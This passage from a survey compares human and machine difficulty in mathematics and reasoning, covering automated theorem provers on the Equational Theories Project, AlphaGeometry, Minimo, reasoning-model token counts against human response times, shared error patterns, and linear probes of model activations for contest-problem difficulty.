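Automated tools settled most of the implications in the Equational Theories Project. Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, later ran Vampire on all of them. Vampire proved all 8,173,585 true implications between different laws and refuted all but 1,062 of the false ones.

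#### True implications

Some true implications were much harder for people than for Vampire. The project's law 1689 is

*x* = (*y* ⋄ *x*) ⋄ ((*x* ⋄ *z*) ⋄ *z*)

It implies that the magma has only one element. Every known proof came from a computer, although the project's participants rewrote one so that people could follow it. In October 2024 Tao called this the hardest true implication he knew of. Weber (2024), in *Is it plausable that all remaining implications are false?*, replied that Vampire proved it in 0.05 seconds.

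Different implications slow down a symbolic prover. Le Floch (2025), in *Which implications are harder for ATPs*, found that Prover9 took longest on implications from laws 450 and 650, needing more than a second and more complicated steps.

Vampire's 62-step proof that law 650 implies law 448 was unintelligible, so Tao asked for another proof by any means. Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026), in *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*, broke Vampire's proof into lemmas, had both Vampire and a second prover, Twee, re-prove each one, and combined the shortest results into a 20-step proof. Twee's own proof had 137 steps. For another implication, the same method cut a proof from 151 steps to 10. As with the Riemann hypothesis, the length of the first proof was a poor guide to the length of the shortest known one.

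#### False implications

A magma that satisfies the first law but not the second refutes the implication between them. Vampire's main method searches for such magmas among finite multiplication tables. Of the 1,062 implications it left open, 310 have only infinite counterexamples, so a longer search through finite tables could not refute them. People often handled such cases with a "greedy" construction, which fills in an infinite table one entry at a time under rules that prevent later conflicts.

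Bolan and colleagues estimate that about two dozen false implications each needed its own delicate construction. The hardest took several months to refute and formalize, and the Lean proof is just over 4,000 lines long. On the difficult cases, language models rarely produced ideas that the participants could not already propose, though these were the public models of 2024 and early 2025.

The participants also tried to settle which implications hold if only finite magmas count. By December 2025 one was still open, apart from its mirror image. Nobody knew whether every finite magma with

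*x* = *y* ⋄ (*x* ⋄ ((*y* ⋄ *x*) ⋄ *y*))

also satisfies *x* = ((*x* ⋄ *x*) ⋄ *x*) ⋄ *x*. This is a shared failure that the symbolic provers cannot have inherited from human proofs. There is also a logical reason to expect trouble with such questions. If a law implies another in all magmas, one can always get from one side of the second law to the other by finitely many substitutions using the first. No such guarantee exists when only finite magmas count.

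People and provers seem to agree more on the false implications than on the true ones, but their results were not independent. The participants used the provers throughout and spent their time on the implications the provers had not settled. Nobody knows how many of the implications the provers did settle would have defeated people working without them. Since the problems need little mathematical background, researchers could find out by giving people a random sample of those implications.

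### AlphaGeometry and contestants' scores

AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's prover for plane geometry, allows a more direct comparison with people. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained its language model from scratch on proofs generated by a program. The program started from nearly a billion random sets of premises, used a symbolic engine to deduce everything it could from each, and then traced each conclusion back to the premises needed to prove it.

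Some proofs used a point that the conclusion doesn't involve. For example, one can prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles by adding the midpoint of the third side. The program moved such points from the problem statement into the proof, so that the language model would learn to add them. The program produced 100 million theorems, about 9 million of which had proofs with added points.

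When AlphaGeometry attempts a problem, its deduction engine first derives what it can. If this does not prove the goal, the language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine runs again. On 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the engine alone solved 14. It solved 18 with hand-written rules for adding points and 25 with the language model.

Trinh and colleagues compared the lengths of AlphaGeometry's proofs with contestants' average scores out of 7. Of the 25 solved problems, contestants did worst on problem 6 from 2000, problem 3 from 2015 and problem 6 from 2019. AlphaGeometry's proofs of these three were also its longest. If proof length were unrelated to human scores, there would be a 1 in 2,300 chance of the three lowest-scoring problems having the three longest proofs. That figure overstates the evidence if the researchers singled out three problems after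 seeing the data, but chance still seems an unlikely explanation.

The easier problems, those with an average score above 3.5, showed no such pattern. There were at most 22 of them, and the correlation between score and proof length was −0.06.

AlphaGeometry had seen no human proofs, yet it needed unusually long proofs for the problems that contestants found hardest, so it cannot have inherited this pattern from human proofs. Long arguments probably make a geometry problem hard for both people and the prover, but the length of AlphaGeometry's proof does not help to predict which of two easier problems people will find harder. The comparison also omits the five problems that AlphaGeometry failed to solve, which would be the most important ones for a study of shared failures.

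#### What AlphaGeometry2 changed

In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the problem language to cover 88 per cent of the olympiad's geometry problems since 2000, up from 66 per cent. They also made the engine over 300 times faster and trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 problems.

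However, AlphaGeometry2 is a less clean test of what provers inherit from human mathematics. Chervonyi and colleagues trained some of its language models from scratch but built others on Gemini models that had already learned from mathematics written in ordinary language.

AlphaGeometry2 attempted but could not solve the sixth problems of 2018 and 2023. Sixth problems are usually among the hardest, so many contestants may well have failed them too. Chervonyi and colleagues attribute the failures to the engine's lack of advanced techniques that both problems call for, such as inversion (a transformation that can turn circles into lines). Proofs without these techniques should exist, but they would be longer and need more added points. A contestant who had never learned inversion would face the same obstacle. The obstacle is intrinsic for reasoners limited to the engine's rules, but people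 chose those rules.

### A prover that invents its own problems

Minimo goes further than AlphaGeometry because it starts with only a subject's axioms and has no subject-specific engine. Poesia, Broman and colleagues tested it on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). A single language model, which starts with random parameters, invents conjectures and guides the search for proofs. Training repeats four steps.

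1. The model writes 200 conjectures. At each point, a separate program lists the symbols that could continue a well-formed statement, and the model can choose only among these. Even an untrained model therefore writes grammatical mathematics, though most of it is false or too hard to prove.
2. For each conjecture, Minimo searches a tree of possible proof steps. The model estimates which steps are promising and which positions are likely to lead to a proof. The search stops after 1,000 expansions.
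3. Minimo collects training examples from the searches, including the failed ones. An attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0 must fail, but along the way it may prove 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as if it had been the goal, and the steps towards it become a successful proof.
4. Minimo rates each proved statement by how probable the model considers its proof. The least probable 10 per cent count as hard, the most probable half as trivial and the rest as easy. The model trains on the proofs and ratings, and Minimo then asks it for new conjectures that are hard but provable.

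The third step was essential. At first, Minimo proved only 10 to 20 per cent of its conjectures, and without the relabelled examples it ended up proposing only easy ones. With them, the average proof of its group theory conjectures grew from 2.67 steps to 5 during training.

Minimo also improved on human-written theorems that it had not trained on. These were 35 theorems of logic from a textbook by Stephen Kleene and ten levels of the Natural Number Game. Only the final version proved that, for all *n* and *m*,

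succ(*n*) + *m* = succ(*n* + *m*)

where succ means "add one". The proof requires induction on *m*, because the axioms define addition by recursion on the second number. A beginner has to make the same choice, and the reason for it lies in the axioms rather than in human memory.

That example suggests a match with human difficulty but does not measure one. Minimo's ratings depend on its current abilities, and Poesia and colleagues used the 45 human-written theorems to test whether it improved. A comparison with human difficulty would need people's results on the same theorems. Because there are so few theorems and all are elementary, the comparison could detect only a strong relationship.

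Unlike people, Minimo cannot save a theorem and use it as a lemma, so it starts every proof from the axioms, which puts most of modern mathematics out of its reach. Its harder conjectures tended to be longer rather than deeper. Its group theory conjecture with the longest proof was that if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))), where *e* is the identity element. Few mathematicians would care about this statement, and anyone who knows that multiplying by *e* changes nothing can see it is true.

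### Human concepts in a chess program

The chess program AlphaZero is the best-known example of a system that came to resemble people without copying them. It reached superhuman strength by training only on games against itself. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that linear predictors could recover many human chess concepts, including threats and material balance, from its internal activations. These concepts were evidently useful to AlphaZero for winning, as they are to people.

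A prover could likewise arrive at human-like lemmas or strategies because they suit the mathematics. So even if a prover trained on human proofs, a resemblance to human reasoning doesn't establish that it inherited that reasoning from them. The chess result covers only concepts, though, and two players who both keep track of threats can still make different mistakes.

### Human choices that remain

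None of these systems is free of human influence. AlphaGeometry draws its random premises from a list of constructions that people wrote, including standard objects such as the centroid and excentre of a triangle. Trinh and colleagues attribute the system's rediscovery of some well-known theorems to this list. Its synthetic theorems do differ from human ones in that most lack the symmetry people like.

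For symbolic provers, the search settings can matter as much as the problem. When Bolan and colleagues were looking for single laws that define a group, Prover9 took several hours to prove that one law makes right multiplication one-to-one (different elements stay different when multiplied on the right by the same element). With better settings, it took 0.2 seconds. Under a one-minute limit, the same prover would have failed to prove the theorem with the first settings and succeeded with the second.

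People also choose what the libraries and tests contain. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaProof, reports that gaps in Mathlib's geometry made it impractical even to state many olympiad questions. AlphaGeometry's test covered only the 75 per cent of suitable geometry problems that its language could express. To test Minimo, Poesia and colleagues selected human-written theorems that have reasonable proofs without lemmas, which excluded the theorems it would be most likely to fail to prove.

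These choices make the systems hard to compare. If Minimo matched human difficulty less closely than NanoProof did, the cause could be the lack of human proofs or a difference in axioms, search method or model size.

### Varying the dose of human proofs

A cleaner experiment would vary the number of human proofs and keep everything else the same. Researchers could train copies of one small prover on, for example, 0, 10,000, 30,000 and 90,000 human proofs. Machine-generated proofs would make up the difference, so that every copy received the same amount of training. All the copies would then attempt the same set of theorems that already had human difficulty scores. If provers inherit human difficulty from the proofs they train on, the copies trained on more human proofs should match those scores more closely.

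The copy with no human proofs would at first produce few valid tactics. Minimo avoids this problem by choosing from a list of permitted steps, and every copy in the experiment could do the same.

In the linear model with equal variances, full inheritance raises the correlation with human difficulty from 0.50 to 0.82. The standard approximation for comparing two correlations shows how many theorems are enough to detect a change:

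*n* = 3 + 2 × (2.8 / difference)²

Here the difference is between the inverse hyperbolic tangents of the two correlations, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, as in the calculation for the crossed design. For a rise from 0.50 to 0.82, about 50 theorems per dose would be enough. If the largest dose produced only a quarter of full inheritance, the correlation would rise to 0.62, and the experiment would need about 550 theorems per dose. Giving every copy the same theorems reduces these numbers, but each copy must attempt each theorem many times for its success rate to measure difficulty reliably.

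Human proofs would probably also make the prover stronger, which can change how closely its results match human results even if it inherits no human-specific difficulty from them. Researchers could compensate by giving weaker copies more search time until all copies solved about the same share of the theorems.

Human proofs expose the prover to the subjects people study as well as the way they reason. To separate these effects, researchers could train another copy on machine-written proofs of the same theorems. If its results matched human difficulty just as well, the choice of theorems would be the likelier cause. If the match improved only in copies trained on human-written proofs, that would point to the way people write proofs.

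Two of the geometry studies contain parts of this design. Trinh and colleagues trained AlphaGeometry on 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of its data, and with 20 per cent it still solved 21 of the 30 problems. But the proofs were all synthetic, so the amount of human proof data was zero in every run. Chervonyi and colleagues came closer when they trained models on the same geometry data, some from scratch and others after pretraining on human mathematics. The two kinds of model learned slightly different skills, and AlphaGeometry2 solved more problems by combining them. To test inheritance, researchers would need to check whether the problems solved only by the models trained from scratch are unusually hard for people.

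## Comparing effort and errors as well as successes

Most of the comparisons so far count only successes and failures, which discards a lot of information. A prover that finds a proof in a second gets the same score as one that needs a week, and a solver that relies on a false lemma gets the same score as one that runs out of time. Measuring effort reveals differences among the problems that both solvers solve, and examining mistakes does the same for those that both fail. Measuring effort is most useful when a prover solves nearly everything, because kappa then has almost no room to vary.

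Nearly all of this research concerns language models working on short puzzles and questions, especially reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. None of the studies below tested a formal prover.

### Response times and token counts

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and reasoning models the same problems from seven kinds of task. The tasks ranged from simple sums to the ARC challenge, in which the solver infers the rule by which coloured grids change and applies it to a new grid. The researchers timed the people but counted the tokens in each model's written reasoning, or trace, because timing the models would mostly have measured the hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains.

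Problems that took people longer also tended to produce longer model traces. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report a mean within-task correlation of 0.57 for DeepSeek-R1. According to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), the figure ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 across tasks. Average times and average token counts for the seven tasks correlated at 0.97.

The correlation of 0.97 is less informative than it looks, because it comes from seven points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.81 to nearly 1, and because grid puzzles unsurprisingly take everyone more work than sums. The correlations within tasks are more interesting because they concern problems of the same kind.

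Intrinsic hardness could produce both results without any inheritance. Lee et al. (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, looked for the trace length at which a model is most likely to be right. This length increased with the number of steps over which the model had to track a changing state, but not with the number of possible states. Suppose a ball is hidden under one of several cups, and somebody keeps swapping the cups. More swaps would call for a longer trace, but more cups would not. People also take longer when there are more swaps, since each swap depends on the one before. More cups would probably strain human memory, so varying the swaps and the cups separately could help distinguish intrinsic from human-specific difficulty.

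### Objections to the comparison

Three letters criticised the study, and de Varda and colleagues answered each of them.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) changed how much the model gpt-oss-120b wrote, and in one condition removed its reasoning trace. Accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. On 12 arithmetic problems, people took longer over two-digit numbers than one-digit numbers, but the model wrote about the same amount for both.

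Vankov and colleagues proposed another source for the correlation. Training data may pair harder problems with longer demonstrations, so a model could learn the usual length of answers to each kind of problem. If people wrote the demonstrations, the model's answer lengths would reflect a human pattern of effort, whether or not the same problems were hard for the model.

Some evidence supports the premise. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) cites earlier work on HARP, a collection of American contest problems, in which solutions by both models and people became longer as the difficulty ratings rose. But intrinsic hardness would also produce this pattern, because a problem that needs more steps needs a longer solution whoever writes it. Even if a model only copied typical solution lengths, those lengths would partly reflect intrinsic hardness.

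Critics pointed to long traces for sums like 2 + 2. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and reflect important aspects of a problem's complexity. Hu and Wang, citing this reply, attribute the long traces to a minimum amount that a model writes however trivial the sum, with length increasing from there.

The accuracy result has a simpler explanation for the easiest tasks. Reasoning models answer nearly all the arithmetic problems correctly, and if a model can add two numbers without a trace, removing the trace does not reduce its accuracy. The result still shows that much of the text was unnecessary. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) similarly reports that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps in models' traces for mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer. Token counts are therefore a rough measure of effort at best,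 though they may be more meaningful near the limit of a model's ability. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that a higher effort setting improved accuracy on the hardest third of the problems.

Marin Dujmović objected that two systems can behave similarly while working by different mechanisms, giving a bird and a car as an example. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match in behaviour needs explaining, and that they were not claiming a shared algorithm. Their reply fits the intrinsic explanation well, since a problem that is hard for any reasoner should take more effort whatever the mechanism.

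Yueqing Hu, also the first author of the Hu and Wang study, argued that a trace may be scaffolding, text that helps the model produce its next words without recording the computation behind them. De Varda and colleagues answered that a trace's length can track the effort of thinking even if the trace isn't faithful, and that people's descriptions of their own reasoning aren't fully reliable either. Their answer is reasonable, since timing how long people think also doesn't reveal what they are thinking. But it assumes that extra tokens go with extra work, which Vankov and colleagues dispute.

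### Carrying with digits and with words

Hu and Wang tested two sizes of the GPT-OSS model at three effort settings on six of the tasks. Within each task, the correlation with human times was almost the same at every setting. They concluded that training determines how a model distributes its effort.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the high setting produced about as many tokens as the low one. Hu and Wang warn in their methods section that a stable correlation would be uninformative in that case, but they still interpret it. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

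Their comparisons within arithmetic are more useful. They checked whether the models wrote more for subtraction than addition, for sums with a carry than without, for three numbers than two, and for two-digit numbers than one-digit ones. Across two models, two formats and three settings, these four contrasts gave 48 comparisons, and 47 went in the expected direction. The three settings gave nearly the same results, so it is fairer to count 16 comparisons, but the result would still be unlikely if the models wrote the same amount for every problem.

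The carry comparison is the most relevant to inheritance. Adding 27 + 15 requires a carry because the units sum to 12, while 21 + 15 requires none. People were slower on carry problems when they were written in digits (*p* = 0.007). When the problems were written in words, as in "twenty-seven plus fifteen", the difference was smaller and not significant (*p* = 0.26). The larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern in its token counts, but the smaller one did not reproduce it reliably.

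It isn't certain that the effect depends on the format even in people. One significant result and one non-significant result can differ by chance. The test statistics were 2.80 for digits and 1.13 for words. If the two estimates are independent and equally precise, the statistic for the difference between them is

(2.80 − 1.13) / √2 ≈ 1.18

which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.24.

If the pattern is real, intrinsic hardness can explain only part of it. Whether a sum needs a carry depends on the base in which the numbers are written. Adding 27 and 15 needs a carry in base ten but not in base nine, where they are written 30 and 16. The extra step is unavoidable only for reasoners that add column by column in base ten. It explains why carrying takes them more effort, but not why the added effort should shrink when words replace digits, since the sum is the same.

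One possible reason is noise. Number words take people longer to read, and a model may spend tokens converting them into digits. Variation in this extra work could hide a small carry effect in both people and the model, even if the model did not inherit the pattern from people. Alternatively, the model may have learned the pattern from human writing. People normally add columns of digits, so worked examples of carrying mostly contain digits, and a model trained on them might write out the carry more often when a problem uses digits.

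The pattern could also come from tokenization, the way a model's input is cut into pieces. Many tokenizers keep a two-digit number whole but split "twenty-seven" into parts. A model given digits may therefore have to separate the tens from the units before it can carry, while the words already separate them. In that case, the format would change the machine-only difficulty *M*, and the resemblance to people would be a coincidence.

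Putting a space between the digits would help test whether tokenization causes the model's carry effect, because each digit would then usually get its own token. If the model's effect shrank but the human one did not, tokenization would be the more likely cause. Sums in an unfamiliar base would show whether the effect depends on the kind of worked example people write.

### What happens after distillation

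Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger "teacher". *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with students trained this way. The average correlation between token counts and human response times was 0.64 for the teacher and 0.34 for the students (*p* = 0.044).

This counts against the simplest version of Vankov and colleagues' explanation. The length of the teacher's traces follows human difficulty fairly closely, so a student that learned typical lengths from them should have kept most of the correlation. Hu and Wang infer that the match between length and human difficulty comes from reinforcement learning. If they are right, the match more likely comes from the demands of the problems than from imitation, because the rewards were for correct answers.

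But the student models were also smaller, and a weaker model may write at length for other reasons, such as losing track of its reasoning. With a *p*-value of 0.044, the result could also be due to chance. The comparison lacks a control model of the students' size trained with reinforcement learning.

Many formal provers also train by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, so they allow a similar comparison. Researchers could record how many tactics a prover such as NanoProof tries on each theorem before and after reinforcement learning. The match between these counts and human difficulty scores should be strongest before reinforcement learning if it comes mainly from imitation, but should survive or grow afterwards if it comes from the theorems themselves, as long as the prover solves enough of them to compare.

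### Where the match is weaker

Long questions take more time to read, which can inflate any correlation between human times and token counts. Arthur controlled for this in a study of abductive reasoning, the search for the best explanation of some facts. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The expected answer is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the alternative is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

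Arthur tested 120 people on 160 such items, about 40 per person. The token counts of all seven reasoning models still correlated with human times after adjustment for length, at 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, reached 0.20, not significantly lower than the 0.33 of DeepSeek-R1. Averaging 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B with some randomness raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. A study of provers could likewise average several searches per theorem.

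Arthur chose abduction because an item's logical form does not indicate its difficulty, so a model could not simply write more when a problem looked hard. But abduction is less suited to studying inheritance, because the expected answer depends on what people find plausible, and an item has no proof whose length could make it hard for every reasoner. Models learn what is plausible largely from human writing, so some of their agreement with people may well be inherited.

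In *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), the match between reasoning tokens and human times mostly disappeared. Italian speakers judged which of two options was closer in meaning to a target, with made-up words as either the options or the target. Of eight correlations between tokens and times, one was significant, at 0.28. If there were no relationship, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. But with only 50 items per experiment, a true correlation of 0.3 would have gone undetected nearly half the time.

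Tokenization may also contribute. People can pick up hints from any part of an invented word, but a model receives the word already split in one fixed way, which may not preserve the hint. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, a real Italian diminutive ending, but breaks *silargloipe* into four uninformative pieces. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the models had seen too little Italian.

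Helzerman and colleagues came closest to contest mathematics. They compared the solution lengths of six non-reasoning language models with experts' difficulty ratings. The correlation was moderate on HARP but below 0.10 on 360 Putnam problems. The Putnam problems cover only three difficulty levels, which would reduce any correlation, yet human scores on the same problems correlated with the ratings at 0.80. Perhaps most of these problems were so far beyond the models that the length of a failed attempt had little to do with difficulty. AxiomProver, by contrast, solved all its Putnam problems and tended to use more tokens on the later ones.

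#### People who give up

Effort can also differ among attempts at a single problem. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed part of de Varda and colleagues' data to compare successful and failed attempts. On the ARC grids, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle. The reasoning models, however, produced longer traces when they failed. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer model traces, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30.

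Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter, so some people apparently stopped early. Failed model traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "hmm", than successful traces of similar length.

The intuitive reasoning task showed a similar contrast, but the results on relational reasoning were less clear. When Han-yu Wang analysed people and models separately on the relational task, successful attempts were longer for both. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on this task. The data contain one attempt per model on each problem, so attempts at the same problem can only be compared across models. A model that is both weaker and wordier than the others could therefore produce part of the pattern.

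A person who gives up after five minutes and a prover that exhausts a three-day budget have both failed, but the person may have decided that the problem wasn't worth more time. Han-yu Wang proposes randomly assigning token budgets to attempts and measuring how the chance of success changes. The equivalent experiment for provers would be easy to run, because every search already has a budget. For people, researchers would need to pay participants to continue, or at least record when they stopped.

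### Mistakes that people typically make

Knowing what a solver got wrong can separate explanations that a shared failure cannot. Suppose people who fail on certain problems usually make the same mistake. A prover that has inherited the tendency makes it in 60 per cent of its failures, and a prover that has not makes it in 20 per cent. If the mistake appears in 6 of 10 shared failures, and these are independent, the odds in favour of inheritance rise by a factor of

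(0.6 / 0.2)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.8)⁴ ≈ 46

If both provers fail equally often, the ten failures alone would not change the odds. The figures are invented, and in practice the 20 per cent would have to come from a prover that never learned from people.

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave language models the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, when is the cave half full? Many people answer 30 days, but the right answer is 59. They wrote 150 new questions like this, so that models could not have memorised the answers, and sorted the responses into correct, tempting and other. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

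| Solver | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer | Tempting answers as a share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 89% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% | 25% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

GPT-3-curie is closer to people in accuracy than the larger GPT-3-davinci-003, but GPT-3-davinci-003 makes more human-like mistakes. Smaller models often misunderstood the question or gave irrelevant answers, while GPT-3-davinci-003 understood enough to give the intuitive wrong answer that the question was designed to elicit. ChatGPT-4 avoided that answer, and it still got 88 per cent right when Hagendorff and colleagues told it to answer without explanation.

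The resemblance between GPT-3-davinci-003 and people does not establish that the model inherited its habit of halving 60 from them. Halving is a shorter calculation than working backwards from the last day, so any solver that tends to take shortcuts might do it. The habit was also easy to change, as the model's accuracy on doubling problems rose from 12 to 92 per cent after seven solved examples.

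Written reasoning can make mistakes less or more like people's. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, tempting wrong answers fell from 80 to 29 per cent, but other wrong answers rose from 15 to 43 per cent. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) studied a task where the solver gathers uncertain evidence and then decides. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, they found that with more reasoning, the models' departures from the best possible decisions became more like people's, though the models still gathered evidence differently from people.

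People and DeepSeek-R1 also made overlapping mistakes on Arthur's abductive items. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on items the model answered correctly and 47.8 per cent of the time on items it got wrong. Each item has only two options, so when a person and the model both got an item wrong, they chose the same answer. But about half of people's answers to the items the model got wrong disagreed with the answer key, so the key may be doubtful. Some of the shared mistakes could be reasonable readings of an ambiguous story.

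### Models that make the same mistakes

Two studies from 2025 compared language models' wrong answers with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to agree more, but large and accurate models made similar mistakes even when they shared neither.

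Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a refined version of kappa. The usual version counts any two wrong answers as agreement, but theirs counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of the probability that each model gives to every option. By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

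For studies of provers, this means that ten strong models with the same failure are not ten independent pieces of evidence. As with the numerical estimates discussed earlier, the failure could come from similar training text, but it could also come from the questions. Writers of multiple-choice tests often base the wrong options on common human misunderstandings, so a model that is merely unsure would have mostly human mistakes to choose from.

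Errors in the answer key are another possible cause, and they matter more as models improve. If a model is almost always right, a larger share of its apparent mistakes will be questions with a faulty key, and other strong models will give the same "wrong" answer. The equivalent in Lean is a mistranslated theorem, on which every sound prover will fail if the translation is false.

### Mistakes in a Lean search

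Lean rejects invalid proofs, so a prover's mistakes appear in its search and not in the result. A study could look for them in the lemmas the prover proposes, the branches it abandons and the cases it overlooks.

False lemmas are the easiest mistakes to identify, because a prover can sometimes refute them. Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that it never gives a negative result, and 3 − 5 is 0. The lemma (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* is therefore false when *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, because the left side is 5. A prover that keeps proposing this lemma is applying a rule that people learn for ordinary subtraction. The conjectures that Seed-Prover refutes in its heavy setting would be a ready source of such mistakes. Minimo's false conjectures could help show which mistakes arise even without human mathematics.

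Abandoning a branch is a mistake only if the branch could have led to a proof. Once somebody has found a proof, researchers can return to the point where the search left that route, supply the next step and let the prover continue. If the prover now succeeds, it failed earlier because it overlooked or undervalued that step. Researchers could then check whether mathematicians who attempted the theorem also considered the step and rejected it. Mathematicians' comments while working would be better evidence than their finished proofs, which usually leave out dead ends.

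A prover cannot omit a case within a Lean proof, because every unproved goal remains open. But it can omit one earlier, in an informal plan or in the statement of a lemma. For example, Lean sets division by zero equal to zero, so *x*/*x* = 1 is false when *x* = 0. A prover that leaves out the condition *x* ≠ 0 makes the same mistake as a student who divides by *x* without checking that it is nonzero. A prover that states the case correctly but fails to prove it has not made this mistake.

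Researchers would first have to set aside errors in writing Lean, which were so common in the FATE tests that they would obscure the other mistakes. Experts could then classify the remaining mistakes without knowing whether a person or a prover had made them.

Even a false lemma that people and provers share may come from the problem itself. In the tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the tempting wrong answer of 4,048 follows from the formula 2*n* − 2 for an *n* by *n* grid. The formula is correct for grids up to 3 by 3 but fails at 4 by 4, where five tiles (a 2 by 2 tile in the centre and four dominoes around it) are enough instead of six. Any solver that worked out the three smallest cases and looked for a pattern could make the same mistake, even if it had learned nothing from people.

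## Looking for human difficulty inside the model

Researchers can observe a model's failures, effort and mistakes without looking inside it. They can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a problem, and test whether these contain information about how hard people find that problem. The difficulty studies below tested language models that answer in ordinary prose, not formal provers.

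### How a linear probe works

A language model represents each token of a problem as a list of several thousand numbers, which every layer of the network recalculates. A linear probe is a weighted sum of one such list, usually taken from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything:

predicted difficulty = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*_d*h*_d + *b*

The *h*s are the activations. Researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimise the average squared gap between predicted and actual difficulty, often with a penalty on large weights. The model itself stays unchanged.

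A probe with several thousand weights could fit the scores of 640 training problems exactly, even if the scores were random, so only its predictions on held-out problems, which were not used in training, are informative. The usual measure is the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, which is 1 if the probe puts the held-out problems in the right order and about 0 if its predictions are unrelated to difficulty.

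Researchers also have to choose which layer and token to probe. If they try hundreds of combinations and report the best result, some of that probe's success will be luck. It is safer to choose the combination on one set of problems and test the chosen probe once on another.

### Sixty models and two sets of problems

Most of these studies take their human difficulty scores from *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which includes 3,975 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and related contests. It uses item response theory to turn the percentage of students who solved each problem into a difficulty score from 0 to 1. A question about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes scores 0.134, while one about the greatest number of distinct integers in a 16 by 16 table, with at most four in any row or column, scores 0.784.

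Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models, using 500 of these problems. The best probe reached a correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty on held-out problems, and the worst reached 0.82. The worst was on a model with half a billion parameters, which can presumably solve few of the harder problems, so a model evidently doesn't need to be good at contest mathematics to encode this information.

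The best correlation was only 0.58 for difficulty scores based on language models' results. Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models encode what people find hard better than what models find hard. But the human scores were for contest problems, whereas the model scores were for GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. The gap in correlation could therefore reflect the different problems rather than whose difficulty the scores measured. The contrast is also less clear because Ding and colleagues found that the GSM8K scores mostly agreed with people's judgements of which of two questions was harder.

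Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, during reinforcement learning that raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 64.7 to 76.2 per cent. They trained new probes at every step. The probes for human difficulty stayed stable or improved, while those for GSM8K difficulty lost up to half their correlation in some layers. After adjustment for the training step, better human-difficulty probes were associated with higher accuracy (*p* < 0.001).

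Training again rewarded correct answers, so imitation of people is an unlikely cause. Training may instead have sharpened distinctions that help to solve problems and also predict human difficulty. However, the evidence comes from one training run, and successive versions of a model are so similar that treating them as independent observations makes the *p*-value too small.

### Human difficulty and the model's own success

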